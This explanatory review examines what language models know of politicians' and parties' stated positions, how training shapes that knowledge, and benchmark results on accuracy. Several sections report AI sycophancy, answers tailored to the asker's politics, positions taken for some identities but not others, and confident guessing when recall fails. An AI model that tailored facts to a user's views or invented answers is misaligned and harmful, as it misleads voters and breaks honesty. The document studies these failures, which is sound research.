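# What language models know of politicians' stated positions, and whether they fit their answers to the person asking

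## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models, and people use these chatbots to learn about politics, including where parties and politicians stand. Timoneda (2026) reports in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that OpenAI's and Google's systems each have over 900 million monthly users, by the companies' own figures, and that many of these users ask for political information.

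Suppose one of those users asks whether Senator John Thune supports the GENIUS Act. Thune is the Republican majority leader of the US Senate, and the act sets federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The correct answer is yes, although he once voted against advancing the bill. On 8 May 2025 the Senate voted on a cloture motion, which ends debate and needs 60 votes, that would have let it take up the bill. The motion failed by 48 to 49, and the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of Congress, lists Thune among the noes. In a speech right afterwards he told the Senate "I strongly support this bill" and explained that he had voted no so that he could bring it up again. Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025) also reports that he switched his vote to no for this reason. On 17 June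 the bill passed by 68 to 30, according to that day's Congressional Record (2025). A list of the votes by the writer Molly White shows Thune voting for it, along with every other Republican except Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, who voted no, and Tom Cotton, who did not vote.

A chatbot may lack the facts, or have only the May vote, and answer that Thune opposed the bill. Or it may have all the facts but give different accounts to different people, answering "Thune strongly supports it" to someone who has mentioned owning cryptocurrency and "Thune voted against it" to someone who has called cryptocurrency a scam. The second answer is hard to catch because it is true but incomplete. Whether a model has the facts and whether it reports them the same way to everyone are separate questions, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

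### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run vast amounts of text through it and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Much of that text comes from the public web, which includes a lot of material by politicians and even more about them by journalists. In a disclosure under European Union law, OpenAI lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, and says it filters training data to reduce personal information. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a web crawl open to "most forms of publicly available online data".

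A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Timoneda's example, such a model may well follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on prompts paired with good answers, and a few thousand pairs can be enough to teach it to answer prompts in general. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them from best to worst, and the developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Some developers now have another AI model do part of the ranking.

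The ranking step matters to the question of equal treatment because people may prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for such answers across three large sets of human rankings, so the strength of this preference is less clear than writers on the subject often assume.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, without consulting documents. It is limited by the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or no text. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 may therefore have learned how Thune voted in 2025, but Claude Opus 3 cannot have.

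Models commonly get information about events after their cutoff in two ways. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. The programmer Simon Willison published part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which describes US export controls that had led to a suspension of access to Anthropic models. These events came after the cutoff, and according to the prompt, Claude knows of them "only from this notice". The prompt also instructs the model to describe the controls fairly and leave out personal opinions.

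The other way is retrieval, which means supplying the model with documents, for instance from a web search, before it answers. The German service wahl.chat, for example, searches the parties' manifestos and has a model write a reply from what it finds. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) gives some idea of how much supplied text can matter. Seven models were asked to rate, on a four-level scale, how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties had put on various issues. The models picked the right level 22.4% of the time from parametric knowledge and 95.6% of the time when the answers were in the prompt. The second figure is closer to an upper limit than to what retrieval would achieve in practice, since a real search has to find the right document first.

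### What counts as a stated position

A stated position is whatever a politician or party has put on record about an issue, whether in a speech, an interview, a vote, a manifesto or an answer to a questionnaire. It does not depend on what they privately believe. A politician's stated positions can still contradict each other, as Thune's did within a single day.

Cases like Thune's also arise without a quirk of Senate procedure. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it, as MeriTalk reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn offered the amendment that removed it, shortly after she dropped an agreement with Cruz on a weaker version, according to Axios (2025). Where Blackburn stood on the ban therefore depends on the date.

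Party discipline is one reason the different kinds of record diverge. *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences* (2015), a study of the Swiss parliament, treats votes as partly strategic because party leaders punish members more readily for their votes than for their speeches. On an energy bill, it found larger differences within parties in the speeches than in the roll calls. Time is another reason. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2010), in *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament*, compared what Swiss members had stated before an election with how they voted after it, between 2003 and 2009, and found agreement in about 85% of cases. Changes were more likely among new members and on votes where the public could not see who voted which way. The strongest factor was whether the earlier statement had gone against the majority of the member's own party group. So "where does this person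 stand?" is most likely to have two defensible answers for the politicians who most often depart from their party, who are also the ones a reader might most want a chatbot's help with.

Manifestos belong to parties rather than individual politicians. The best-known data on them, from the Manifesto Project, measures how much of its manifesto a party devoted to an issue. Attia and Chudziak, who use that data, distinguish this from the side the party took.

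Questionnaires are a tidier source of stated positions. A voting advice application asks parties or candidates to respond to a list of policy statements, publishes their official answers, and shows voters whose answers are closest to their own. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat uses 38 statements per election, and each party answers "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" and gives its reasons. Switzerland's smartvote does much the same for individual candidates. Researchers testing a language model can use these answers as an answer key because they come directly from the politicians.

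Even with a key, a model can score points without knowing anything. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) collected 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat answers from 64 German parties, and 47.5% of them were "agree". A program that always answered "agree" would therefore score 47.5%. The score from giving the same answer to every question is called the constant-answer baseline, and a model has to beat it before its score counts as evidence of knowledge.

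What a test measures also depends on exactly what the tester asks. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Wahl-O-Mat statements in several ways. When a model is told to agree or disagree with a statement, it gives its own political answer. When it is asked how a named party responded to the statement, it reports the party's position. When the prompt begins "I am", followed by the name, party and biography of a real German politician, the model is answering someone it may take to be that politician. Senator Bernie Sanders's interview with Claude is a real-life example of this last case. A model could report a right-wing party's positions perfectly even if its own answers lean left, or get them wrong even if it has no lean.

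### When the answer depends on who asks

The asker is the person asking the question. An identity cue is information about who the asker is, such as a name, party or biography, that doesn't state an opinion. "I am a Republican county chair" is an identity cue, while "I think stablecoins are a racket" is an opinion, though a model may infer something about the asker's identity from it.

Tailoring is a neutral term here for any change in an answer caused by who the asker seems to be or what they seem to believe. In Timoneda's study, scripted users told six chatbots how they felt about pineapple on pizza and then asked for a verdict, and all six shifted towards the user's taste. Tailoring also includes taking a position for one person and declining to take one for another.

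Some tailoring is useful. Personalisation means adapting answers to a person's preferences, values or knowledge to serve them better. For example, a model might explain cloture when it reports Thune's vote to someone new to American politics, but not to a congressional aide. Personalisation does not require the model to agree with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that models discussing politics recognise the user's views and introduce other perspectives where appropriate.

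Sycophancy is tailoring that moves an answer towards the asker's views at the expense of accuracy or balance. A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with a user that Thune has always fought the cryptocurrency industry and cites the May vote, but not if it agrees that he backed the GENIUS Act, which is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build this distinction into their grading by first deciding whether the user's claim deserves agreement, then judging the reply. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with long-term memory, likewise uses the word only for personalisation that puts agreement with the user above objectivity or factual accuracy. In practice, useful and harmful tailoring occur together. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

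Steerability is how far a described persona can move a model's answers, for whatever reason. A model told "You are Alice Weidel" (the co-leader of the right-wing party AfD) gives answers closer to the AfD's. This isn't flattery, because the user asked the model to play a role. But Batzner and colleagues found that "You are" and "I am" prompts shifted answers in almost the same way, and they concluded that "sycophancy" was the wrong name for what such tests measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word has always implied a person being insincere for gain.

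The objection about motive is fair, but a definition does not need a motive if it considers only whether the change made answers less accurate or less balanced. The "I am" prompts pose a harder problem. On a question of opinion, such as whether Berlin should take more asylum seekers, there is no correct answer to show that a changed answer is worse, and the model may simply have treated the prompt as a request to play a part. Reports of what a politician said are easier to judge. If the report changes with the asker and one version is false, the change has reduced accuracy, whatever caused it.

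### Four cases, and why one conversation cannot tell them apart

Together, the two questions distinguish four things a chatbot might be doing when someone asks about Thune. It may have the facts and report that Thune supported the bill and that his no vote in May was procedural. It may have the facts but tailor its answer, telling the critic of cryptocurrency only about the no vote. It may lack the facts and admit it, or lack them and guess.

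Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Attia and Chudziak told all seven models they tested to say when they were not confident. Claude Sonnet declined to answer 54.2% of the placement questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined none, though the two gave correct answers at fairly similar rates.

Guesses are hard to tell from knowledge because they are often right. A model that had learned only that Thune is a Republican, and that Republicans mostly favoured the bill, would answer correctly about Thune and nearly every other Republican senator, but wrongly about Hawley and Paul. A model that is guessing might also tailor its answer to whatever the asker has revealed, since it has no fact to go on. The line between having a fact and lacking it is also blurred, because a model can hold a fact in its weights and fail to produce it when asked.

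A single conversation therefore shows very little about why a chatbot answered as it did. "Thune supports it" could come from knowledge or a lucky guess. "Thune voted against it" could come from partial knowledge, a bad guess or tailoring. A refusal may reflect ignorance or a general rule about political topics, or it may depend on the asker. On abortion, Timoneda found that Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost nobody else. If the chatbot is asked to explain its answer, the explanation is open to the same doubts.

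Timoneda points out that differences in treatment show up only when conversations are compared, so a person in just one of them can't see them. The solution comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which the scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, so any systematic difference in the answers could be attributed to that identity. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so Batzner and colleagues put each statement to each model ten times.

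A test of that kind detects tailoring but not knowledge. To measure knowledge, the questions also need an answer key and a baseline. For the GENIUS Act, the tester would ask about Hawley and Paul as well as Thune. They would repeat each question many times, always in a new conversation, posing as an investor in cryptocurrency, as a critic of it, and as someone who reveals nothing about themselves.

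## How a politician's statements get into a model and come back out

On 8 May 2025 Thune's sentence "I strongly support this bill" went into the Congressional Record, and reporters explained the failed vote in their own words. If a web crawl later collects the Record and fifty articles about that day, training on these pages teaches a model to predict their text rather than storing them for later use. Anything the model can then output about Thune is a by-product of learning to make those predictions.

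### From a page to the weights and back

For a text made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training lowers, called the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Suppose an article reads "Thune told colleagues he strongly supports the stablecoin bill". If the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.1 after "strongly", that token adds about 2.3 to the sum, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Training therefore raises the probability of "supports" here by changing weights that also affect related text. After enough such pages, "Yes" becomes a likely continuation of "Does John Thune support the GENIUS Act?", even if no page contained that question.

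The training loss has no term for truth, the date or who is speaking. Suppose 80 pages continue the same opening words with "supports" and 20 continue them with "opposes". The loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the model learns the proportion in which people wrote them. A chatbot that always picks the most likely word will answer "supports" every time. One that samples words in proportion to their probabilities will answer "opposes" in about one conversation in five. Real pages differ in their opening words, so a model can learn more than a raw proportion. For example, it may give the two verbs different probabilities on a page dated June 2025 than on one dated May. Post-training shifts the probabilities again.

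The model answers the same way, starting from the user's question. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Unless the chatbot has a search tool, it doesn't look up the page a fact came from.

### How often, in how many wordings, and about whom

A model is more likely to get a fact right the more often its training text repeats it. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject of a question, and Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects. The models they tested are now several generations old.

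In the newest replication, *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched the 97 million training documents for answers to about 14,000 questions from two standard tests. The larger models, with around two billion parameters (individual weights), were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when one to five did. On questions that people had typed into Google, one of these models got 19.6% right when the search of the training text had found an answer and 0.8% when it had not. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost everything wrong no matter how many documents contained the answer.

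Commercial chatbots are far larger than nanochat, and size changes the picture. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models of known size they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

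where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how much the training text covers it), and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fit gave 1.48 for $\alpha$ and 0.46 for $\beta$. By those numbers, a topic with a tenth of the coverage costs a model about as much accuracy as halving its size would.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation, and the rest depends on other things, such as how developers choose and clean the training text. It also fits the largest models less well. Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, had almost no correlation with coverage, although it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. References are not political positions, but the errors that Smith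 and colleagues describe have political counterparts. The smallest model's political science list consisted of one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, repeated with different publication years. Models in the middle of the range often named a real paper but got the journal or year wrong, much as a chatbot might name a real bill but misreport how a politician voted on it.

Smith and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model stores more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts overlap in the weights. When the model recalls one fact, traces of the others add noise. On this account, repetition strengthens the fact and more parameters reduce the noise. Their data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. If this account is right, the better-covered positions of similar senators interfere when a model recalls the position of a senator with little coverage.

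Varied wording helps as well. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) further trained OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, on specialist material rewritten as textbooks, blog posts and questions with answers, and reports that models learn better with such alternative versions. It also compared versions written by different models and found that the amount of rewritten text was related to how much OLMo-2 learned, while the writing model's own knowledge of the field was not. News coverage unintentionally does similar rewriting for prominent politicians, turning one speech into a headline, a quotation, a fact-check and an argument in a comment section, while a backbencher's speech may exist only as a transcript.

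Much of the effect of prominence is therefore an effect of repetition, and some people are mentioned far more often than others. In the text used to train the models in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), the most-mentioned person on a list appears 9,598 times and the least-mentioned not at all. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave a model only the names of Members of the European Parliament and checked whether the right political group appeared in its reasoning. It did for many members, but more often for those in some groups than in others.

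A model may still not have learned a famous politician's position on a particular issue. Thousands of pages may mention Thune while only two state his view of a minor fisheries bill, and what the model learns about that view depends on those two.

### Stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two went from subject to object, as the article does, and two went from object to subject. The model answered each question eight times, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be correct.

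The strongest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before it replies, they failed to recall 25–33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results section. With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the two storage tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Comparing popular and obscure facts avoids most of this problem, because the same rule applies to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. So in a large model, obscurity seems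 to hurt recall much more than storage. Researchers had usually assumed that models made errors about obscure subjects because they had never learned the facts.

Making a model bigger mostly helps with storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the one-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion version, while recall failures made up a growing part of the errors. Thinking helps with recall. In models built to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

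In the study, rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, but models produced some facts when given the surrounding article text that they did not produce when given a bare question. Adding identifying details, as in "the stablecoin bill that failed a procedural vote in May 2025", may therefore help a user more than rewording the bare question, though Calderon and colleagues did not test such partial hints.

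These percentages are probably too high for politicians' positions. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent matters, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out any fact that could change over time, which rules out most of what a voter would ask about a senator. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found a lower accuracy, 75%, on a different task. It examined a large collection of facts that GPT-4.1 had written out when asked about one subject after another. The model did worst on business and sport, where facts are more often numerical or quickly out of date.

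Some political facts may be missing altogether. Attia and Chudziak point out that hardly anyone writes down what percentage of a manifesto deals with welfare, so a model asked how much a party emphasized welfare may have nothing to recall, however long it reasons.

### "What did she say?" and "who said this?"

A model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to use it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but cannot say who Bob's wife is. The paper's one-billion-parameter model almost never managed such reversals when trained only on statements in one direction, but it managed half of them with a modified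 set of training examples.

This happens because training teaches the model to predict later words from earlier ones. A transcript puts the speaker's name before the speech, so the model learns to go from Thune's name to his words. Transcripts therefore give it practice for questions like "What did Thune say about the stablecoin bill?" but little for "Who said he strongly supported the bill after voting no?", which requires going from the words to the name.

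News reports often put the quotation first, followed by "Thune said", so the model has to predict the name. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal succeeds only when training makes the name a target in this way. They also found little sign that the model then stores one fact it can use in both directions; it seemed more to store two separate entries. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal. A model should therefore find it easier to trace a widely quoted remark to its speaker than a sentence that appears only in the Congressional Record. Tests with real quotations can check this.

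The problem is milder in large models than the word "curse" suggests. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. Letting the model think before answering cut the gap from nine percentage points to two. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. "Was it Thune or Cruz who said this?" should therefore be easier than "Who said this?", even for a model that has stored the same facts about both senators.

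The comparison is fair only if the reverse question has one answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping the two ends of a statement does not always produce a valid question. Many senators have said "I strongly support this bill," so a model should not be marked wrong for being unable to name the speaker from those words alone.

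### Positions that change, come too late or belong to someone else

When a politician changes position, the old articles stay online. An article from June 2025 says in the present tense that Cruz backs the ban on state AI regulation. He later voted to remove the ban, but the article can still go into the training text of a model built years afterwards. If articles about his campaign for the ban outnumber those about the final vote, training favours the earlier position. Smith and colleagues cite research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which well-covered facts suppress the recall of related, less-covered ones. A late reversal by a politician with a long record fits that description well. Dates in the training text help only if the model connects them with the position, and a user who asks "Does Cruz support the ban?" gives no date.

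A training cutoff can make an answer misleading even when the facts in it are true. A model whose training text ends on 1 June 2025 may have learned of Thune's no vote but not of the bill's passage. Without newer information from its developers or a web search, it will keep describing the situation as it stood that spring. Its training text is also likely to cover the last weeks before the cutoff less fully, since people keep writing about a vote long after it happens and a crawl made soon afterwards includes only the first reports.

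Other people wrote much of the text on the web about any given politician. An opponent's post that Thune "voted against crypto", a supporter's post that he "saved" the bill and Thune's own speech all train the same weights. So does satire, and an article that invents a quote from a senator looks much like a news report. A model can learn that some websites publish satire and that campaign pages attack opponents, but a user's question doesn't name the website a claim came from. The model can therefore retain a claim without its source. This makes mix-ups possible but doesn't show how common they are.

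Models may also learn politicians' positions from AI-written text. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by the AI models of xAI, Elon Musk's company. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of US politicians with Wikipedia's and found that Grokipedia portrayed liberals as further left and conservatives as further right. One suggested explanation is that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Some of the difference may be accurate description, because the study used an automated classifier that cannot distinguish an article that takes a side from one that describes a politician's strong views. Other AI systems already cite Grokipedia. If later models also train on it, its slant would add to what they learn about where these politicians stand.

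### Why a model guesses

When recall fails, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token. After the words "the senator voted", web text usually continues with "for" or "against" and hardly ever with an admission that the writer doesn't remember. A model that hasn't learned how the senator voted will divide the probability between those two words, mostly according to the senator's party, and the sentence it produces will read like one based on knowledge.

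Post-training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but common scoring methods discourage this. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average and declining to answer scores zero, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to let the model guess. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p - 1$ on average, which is better than declining only when $p$ is above one half.

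AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, uses the second kind of scoring. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. When it came out, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version.

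Besides the overall score, the firm publishes a "hallucination rate", in effect a rate of guessing. Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than declining or answering only in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rates on the revised test, both at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

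Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, a little over half of those it missed. The most knowledgeable models are fairly seldom wrong, but when they don't know something, they are still more likely to make up an answer than to say so. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, as LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, does at 8%.

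Developers can change this behaviour quickly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from a different set of questions, so it does not show that the newer model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

None of these questions is about where a politician stands, a subject on which the incentive to guess may be stronger. On the GENIUS Act, guessing by party would have matched the votes of 50 of the 53 Republican senators. At that rate, guessing raises a model's score even under a rule that penalizes mistakes. A model trained to decline only when it is probably wrong would therefore still give confident, wrong answers about Hawley and Paul, who broke with their party.

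## How accurately models report party positions

Parties are the easiest political actors to test a model on, because they supply many of the correct answers themselves. One source of these answers is the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that voters used it over 21 million times for the 2021 federal election. A tester who relies on the parties' official replies doesn't have to decide whether a speech or a vote counts for more, as they would with Thune.

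Other answer keys depend on people outside the parties to judge their positions. For the Manifesto Project, trained coders split each manifesto into short statements, assign each statement to a policy category and report what percentage of the manifesto falls into each category. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks specialists on each country to place its parties on scales, such as one from easing immigration to restricting it. Attia and Chudziak cite an audit of manifesto coding that found non-trivial rates of misclassification.

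### What an accuracy of 67% is worth

MÖVE is a benchmark that staff at Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing company, built to help public authorities choose a language model. In the part on parties, Dalerci and colleagues gave 39 models a Wahl-O-Mat statement, the name of a party and the year of the election, and asked in German whether the party had agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. They asked once about each of the 4,788 party positions they had collected from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

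The best accuracy was 0.671, or about 67%. That sounds like two thirds of the way to perfection, but the constant-answer baseline is already 0.475. The fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the model closes:

$$\frac{0.671 - 0.475}{1 - 0.475} = \frac{0.196}{0.525} \approx 0.37$$

Always answering "agree" gets about 2,270 positions right and about 2,510 wrong. The best models get about 940 more right, equal to 37% of the number this method gets wrong.

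The 37% figure measures how much better these models do than answering "agree" every time. It equals the share of answers a model knows only if the model says "agree" whenever it doesn't know. A model that picked at random among the three options when it didn't know would have to know about 51% of the answers to reach the same score. One that guessed from a party's general outlook, and guessed right 60% of the time, would have to know only about 18%.

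The table shows the eight most accurate models. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, also list the release dates.

| Model | Developer | Released | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 0.671 | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | 0.671 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | August 2025 | 0.667 | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 0.663 | 36% |
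| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | March 2025 | 0.645 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 0.624 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | August 2025 | 0.619 | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 0.610 | 26% |

With 4,788 questions, chance can move a score by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the order of the top four models means little. DeepSeek and OpenAI released the two models tied for first before Germany voted in February 2025, so those models cannot have read the parties' replies for that election. They must have worked out the replies from what the parties had said before, or guessed.

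Larger models generally did better, though GPT-4o Mini, which Dalerci and colleagues class as small, tied for first place. European models had no advantage. The median accuracy of small European models was 0.312, below the baseline and even below the one third expected from random picking. A model can score this low if it leans towards "neutral", the correct answer for only 12.8% of positions, or if it fails to follow the instructions.

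The average also gives a lot of weight to parties that few voters ask about. The six parties that dominated German federal politics over most of this period (CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens, FDP, Left and AfD) account for about 900 of the 4,788 positions, less than a fifth, with 38 statements each at four elections. Most of the rest come from parties that never entered the federal parliament, and models tend to be less accurate about subjects their training text rarely mentions. MÖVE's 67% may therefore understate the same models' accuracy on the major parties.

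### Do newer models do better?

The 39 models in MÖVE include no Claude, Gemini or GPT-5, and the newest date from December 2025. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on later models, though it mainly studies how models handle documents supplied to them. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. Its German part has 245 pairs, each combining one of seven leading parties with a statement from the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat.

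In one condition, the researchers removed the documents and told the models to say so if they couldn't find the answer. GPT-5.4 declined every time. Claude and Qwen nearly always noted that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's official stance 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

These figures look far better than MÖVE's, but they cover only the questions the models answered. A model that knows 37% of MÖVE's answers would score 100% if it answered only those questions, but 67% if it had to answer every question and said "agree" whenever it didn't know. The German part of *Polistemics* also leaves out the small parties and covers only the 2025 election, which Peters and colleagues note was close to both models' training cutoffs. The 93% does show that a recent model can recall or infer many positions of leading parties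 without documents. It is not known whether that model would beat DeepSeek R1 on MÖVE's questions, because the two haven't been tested on the same questions.

### Why the big centre parties may be harder

In the GermanPartiesQA knowledge test, models did worst on the SPD, Germany's social democrats, and the CDU/CSU, its conservatives. Between them, these parties have led every postwar federal government, so prominence alone does not determine how accurately models report a party's positions.

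In January 2025, Batzner and colleagues asked six models questions of the form "Does the party [name] respond to the statement [text] with 'Agree', 'Disagree' or 'Neutral'?" The 418 statements came from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. An answer earned a point only if it matched the party's reply exactly. The study scored the models' own political answers less strictly, giving "neutral" half a point against "agree" or "disagree". GPT-4o was the most accurate model, and Command, an older model from Cohere, was the least accurate. Accuracy was particularly low for the SPD and the CDU/CSU.

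Part of the reason may be that centre parties' positions are harder to guess. One of the statements is a proposal to abolish the right of recognised refugees to bring their families to Germany. Someone who has learned only that the AfD wants less immigration and the Left wants more generous asylum rules can predict how both parties replied. That person would struggle to predict the replies of the SPD and the CDU/CSU, which side with the left on some questions and the right on others. Models may therefore know the centre parties' positions just as well but get less help from guessing.

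Coalition government is another possible cause. The SPD and the CDU/CSU governed together until late 2021, and the SPD then led a coalition with the Greens and the FDP, a pro-business party. Coalition partners defend bills that none of them would have written alone. News reports about the SPD's plans in those years often describe a compromise, while the Wahl-O-Mat records the party's own view. A model trained on these reports may give the government's position when asked for the party's.

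The wording of the test question may have made the task harder. Batzner and colleagues' question names the party and quotes the statement but, unlike the prompts in MÖVE, does not give the election or the year. Parties answer the Wahl-O-Mat for state elections through their state branches, so the SPD in Berlin and the SPD in Saxony-Anhalt could answer a similar statement differently. A model that gave the national party's view would be marked wrong wherever the state branch disagreed. This would explain the centre parties' results only if their state branches differ more than other parties' do.

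In another condition of *Polistemics*, the models received two passages that gave opposite accounts of the same party's position. They represented the CDU/CSU's position less well than other parties', even though the training text probably covers it heavily. Peters and colleagues suggest that how models handle such conflicts also depends on how sharply a party defines its positions.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and comparing raw accuracy across parties can mislead because always giving the same answer scores higher for some parties than for others. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that the CDU/CSU agreed with 52% of the statements in a collection of 646 Wahl-O-Mat questions from 2021 to 2025. Always answering "agree" would score 52% for that party, and more for a party that agreed more often. Batzner and colleagues compare their results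 with random picking and with always answering "neutral". If their statements drew a similar mix of replies to MÖVE's, both baselines are easier to beat than always answering "agree". A more informative test would use a separate baseline for each party and separately measure accuracy on the statements where the party broke with its usual allies, as Hawley and Paul broke with theirs on the GENIUS Act.

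### Knowing which party, but not how much

Attia and Chudziak used the Manifesto Project's data to test models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea. The Japanese manifestos are from 2021 and include those of the governing Liberal Democrats and the Communists. The Korean ones are from 2020. The answer key measures how much each party wrote about an issue, not whether it supported or opposed it, so a model could know that the Liberal Democrats want a stronger military and still misjudge how much they wrote about it.

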